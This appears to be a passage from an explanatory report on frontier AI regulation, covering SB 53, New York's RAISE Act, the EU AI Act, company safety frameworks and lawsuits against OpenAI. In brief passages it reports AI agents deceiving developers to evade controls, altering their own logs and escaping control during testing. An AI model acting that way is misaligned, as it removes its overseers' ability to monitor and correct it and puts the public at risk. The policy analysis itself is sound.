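In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than SB 53, which followed a year later. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

The law applies in full to a company that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and has used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors,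 the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't say what the approach has to be, so a company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office reviews incident reports but does not approve models, and the law does not require audits. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and the penalty clause names only the large ones.

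A company may also change its framework at any time. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days after a material change, so it can drop a rule before telling the public.

Developers must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion. It might still count under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Agents that altered their own logs might qualify, though OpenAI could dispute each element.

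SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claims in a blog post to have a safeguard it doesn't have could break this rule without breaching its framework.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the amendments in March 2026. They adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison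 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The important difference between New York's law and California's is the regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office with the power to make rules, housed within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. If the office used that power to specify what a good framework contains, New York could avoid much of the weakness in California's law.

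The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. It leaves frameworks to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which offers one way to comply. Companies that sign the Code write a framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office and submit a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act.

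The Code also contains something close to a pause commitment. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withhold or withdraw it. Anthropic signed in 2025, so it remained bound by that commitment after it dropped the pause from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge them.

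| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in full | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk, wherever they are based |
| Publication | Framework and a report with each model | Much the same | Summaries where needed to manage risk; full documents go to the AI Office |
| Who checks | Attorney general, after the fact | New state office and attorney general | AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
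| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; models already on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 |

Illinois has passed a law similar to California's and New York's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. All these state laws are vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override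 one, and California's SB 53 expressly yields to federal law that pre-empts it.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, just before the law took effect, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in a separate, voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher finds the framework much thinner than that policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so a model could apparently move up a tier without Anthropic having to do anything in particular.

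If Anthropic switched off its filters against biological weapons, it would break its voluntary policy, which promises to maintain or improve them. But if Gallagher is right about the compliance document, the attorney general would struggle to find a breach of that document. He would have to rely on the rule against misleading statements, which would be harder to use if Anthropic amended the policy before switching off the filters.

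A company has reasonable grounds for keeping two documents. Anthropic had revised its policy repeatedly, and a company will hesitate to set ambitious goals if missing one is illegal. Gallagher also reports policy writer Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength, because the technology is moving too fast for legislators to settle on the best standards. That is a good reason not to write laboratory procedures into a statute, but it does not justify letting a company leave its most important safeguards out of the only document the state can enforce.

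### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI wrote a separate compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. In it, the company said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier requires particular safeguards.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done this for any major release since. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, lists the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how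 its practices aligned with particular regulations.

That reply works better for some dangers than for others. OpenAI tested Astra for hacking and for help with weapons and published a rating for each, and it could argue that those ratings are the tiers under another name. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control or, since 2025, for persuasion. Although OpenAI published evidence relevant to loss of control, a reader can't tell from it which tier the company thought the model belonged in, or which safeguards the company therefore owed.

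OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 separately requires a summary of each assessment carried out under the framework, including its results, when the model is released. If the Governance Framework is OpenAI's framework under the law, the company seems to have either skipped an assessment it had promised or omitted a required summary, and either would be a violation. A court could still accept OpenAI's broader reading, and no court has tested the allegation by Midas, a campaigning watchdog.

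As of early December, there appears to have been no penalty or case specifically about the tiers. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws, according to the cover of his complaint.

### What a $1 million penalty deters

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $75,000 a minute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). California's highest penalty for one violation equals about 13 minutes of that revenue.

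| Penalty | Amount | OpenAI's income over |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| SB 53, three violations at the maximum | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act before the amendments, later violation | $30 million | 6.6 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of a year's turnover | About $1.2 billion at this rate | 11 days |

A company weighing a breach would also account for the chance of escaping punishment. If it expected the state to catch and punish three breaches in ten, the expected fine would be $300,000, 30% of the $1 million maximum. OpenAI, which earns about $109 million a day, takes in that much in about four minutes. If finishing an assessment delayed a launch by one day and cost OpenAI 1% of that day's revenue, it would lose about $1.09 million, more than the maximum fine.

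The flat cap also weighs more heavily on smaller developers. For a developer just at California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. A percentage cap, as in the EU, is the same share of revenue for large and small companies.

These fines alone would deter almost nobody, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote new documents to comply with SB 53. One reason may be that a single fine is the least serious consequence of a breach. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and a prosecutor might count every model, every missing assessment or every misleading statement. A lawsuit also lets the state demand emails and test records and question executives under oath. Those powers could be worse than any fine SB 53 allows for a company that controls nearly everything the public knows about its safety work.

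A court judgment could also matter to customers, staff and investors who might ignore a watchdog's accusation. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI is preparing to. American securities law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in the registration documents for such a sale, and investors' losses could run to billions. A safety claim may therefore be better enforced if the company repeats it in a share prospectus than if it appears only in a safety framework.

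In the signalling model set out earlier, the law can make a broken promise more likely to be detected and increase what the company loses when it is, even if the fine is trivial. This happens only if somebody brings cases, and Bonta has not announced any under SB 53's penalty clause.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

Charity law gave California more power over OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general enforce the rules on charitable assets, so in 2025 the company needed California Attorney General Bonta not to object when it turned its business into a more ordinary for-profit corporation. He investigated for about a year and a half. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that he had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Under the deal, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control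 of the company.

Delaware's attorney general negotiated alongside Bonta and published more of the terms. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release even when it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. SB 53 gives nobody outside management a comparable power, although the committee itself consists of OpenAI directors.

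*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of the first year, concludes that OpenAI did the minimum required without serving the agreement's purpose. The agreement required one more director who sat only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September, some weeks before the deadline. His appointment meant that two of the foundation's eleven directors sat only on its board. The other nine also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to supervise. The review also accuses OpenAI of dissolving its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, and expresses doubt that a few part-time directors can do the safety committee's work.

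OpenAI kept the promise that had a number and a date, and anyone could check that it did. The duty to give the committee proper staff and resources has no number or date, so the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether it has been met.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

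The case is largely about voluntary promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies. If a court agrees, a company could face penalties for a safety assurance that no AI statute required it to give.

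OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two figures might be based on different definitions of an incident, and the complaint says the company refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. Other companies' problems would be a weak defence to a charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

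Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That amount is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but courts can count each deceptive message as a separate violation, and 400 violations would reach $1 million. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson this way in a case over pelvic implants.

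The nuisance claim is less certain, and the case has barely begun. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous, and Bonta likewise says that OpenAI knew what its models could do. But OpenAI can answer that it has since rebuilt its testing, so a court has less left to abate.

At least eight states are also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, Boone reports. Florida's suit, filed in June, combines consumer-law claims with negligence and nuisance claims and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, and an executive might find personal liability harder to treat as a business expense. The Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to *OpenAI Report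 Card*.

### The suit to stop frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, went much further and asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

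Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The plaintiffs argue that a company can't lawfully impose a risk it admits it doesn't know how to control.

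The nonprofits face steep obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property themselves, and a general fear of disaster is not enough. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to connect it to some existing legal duty. A judge may also hesitate to shut down an industry that legislators chose to regulate by disclosure. Obeying SB 53 is not a sufficient defense for the companies, though, because that law expressly leaves every other legal duty in place.

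### Stronger rules, and who would write them

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late 2026, after the hack, it was urging California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It asked for independent audits and for controls to shut systems down. OpenAI could adopt both without a statute, but a statute would also bind its competitors.

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. An inspector could check the waiting period using a calendar and access logs, although someone would have to define "much stronger".

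*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets the rules it wants, usually ones that burden newcomers more than itself. Anthropic already employs testers and lawyers, so heavy fixed costs would hurt it less than they would hurt a start-up. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold, as California and New York do, removes much of that problem. The charge is also harder to apply to a power to block training, since Anthropic would be among the first companies whose training could be blocked.

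A month earlier, people who wanted stricter rules had also criticised Anthropic. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and by the time anyone can prove that, the model may already have done the harm or been stolen. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

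Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because a law can cost enough to comply with that it discourages small rivals and still be too weak to stop a large company. The override clause deserves the most suspicion because it could have replaced state laws that already bind Anthropic with a federal law that Anthropic had drafted itself. At least in summary, the November outline is stronger than the leaked bill on the central question of blocking, but it is easier to be bold in an outline than in a bill. The Democrats who take over Congress in January have stressed the need to regulate AI. Any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

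### Do legal duties make companies promise less?

If a law punishes a company for breaking its own rules but sets no minimum rules, the company has an incentive to write fewer of them. Suppose a framework contains ten precise duties, each with a 5% chance of an accidental breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the company replaced them with three vague duties, each with a 1% chance of a provable breach, its risk would fall to about 3%. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second version even if the company intended to keep doing everything in the first.

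Anthropic's compliance framework fits this prediction, as does the response to AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. LawAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted disclosures that appear general, especially OpenAI's, and that the attorney general may have to decide whether they satisfy the law.

The evidence doesn't show that SB 53 made Anthropic abandon its promise to pause, and competition explains the decision better. The promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company had already kept separate from its legal framework. Anthropic dropped it less than two months after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had begun arguing for the policy rewrite in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53.

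OpenAI, by contrast, promised more in the framework it wrote for regulators than in its voluntary one. Its Governance Framework covers the same four dangers that the EU's Code tells signatories to assess, and two of them, loss of control and harmful manipulation, were missing from the voluntary framework. This is probably because the Code names risks that a framework has to cover, while SB 53 mostly names headings. California could name risks too without writing technical standards, and it could require companies to give notice before they weaken a rule instead of up to 30 days afterwards.
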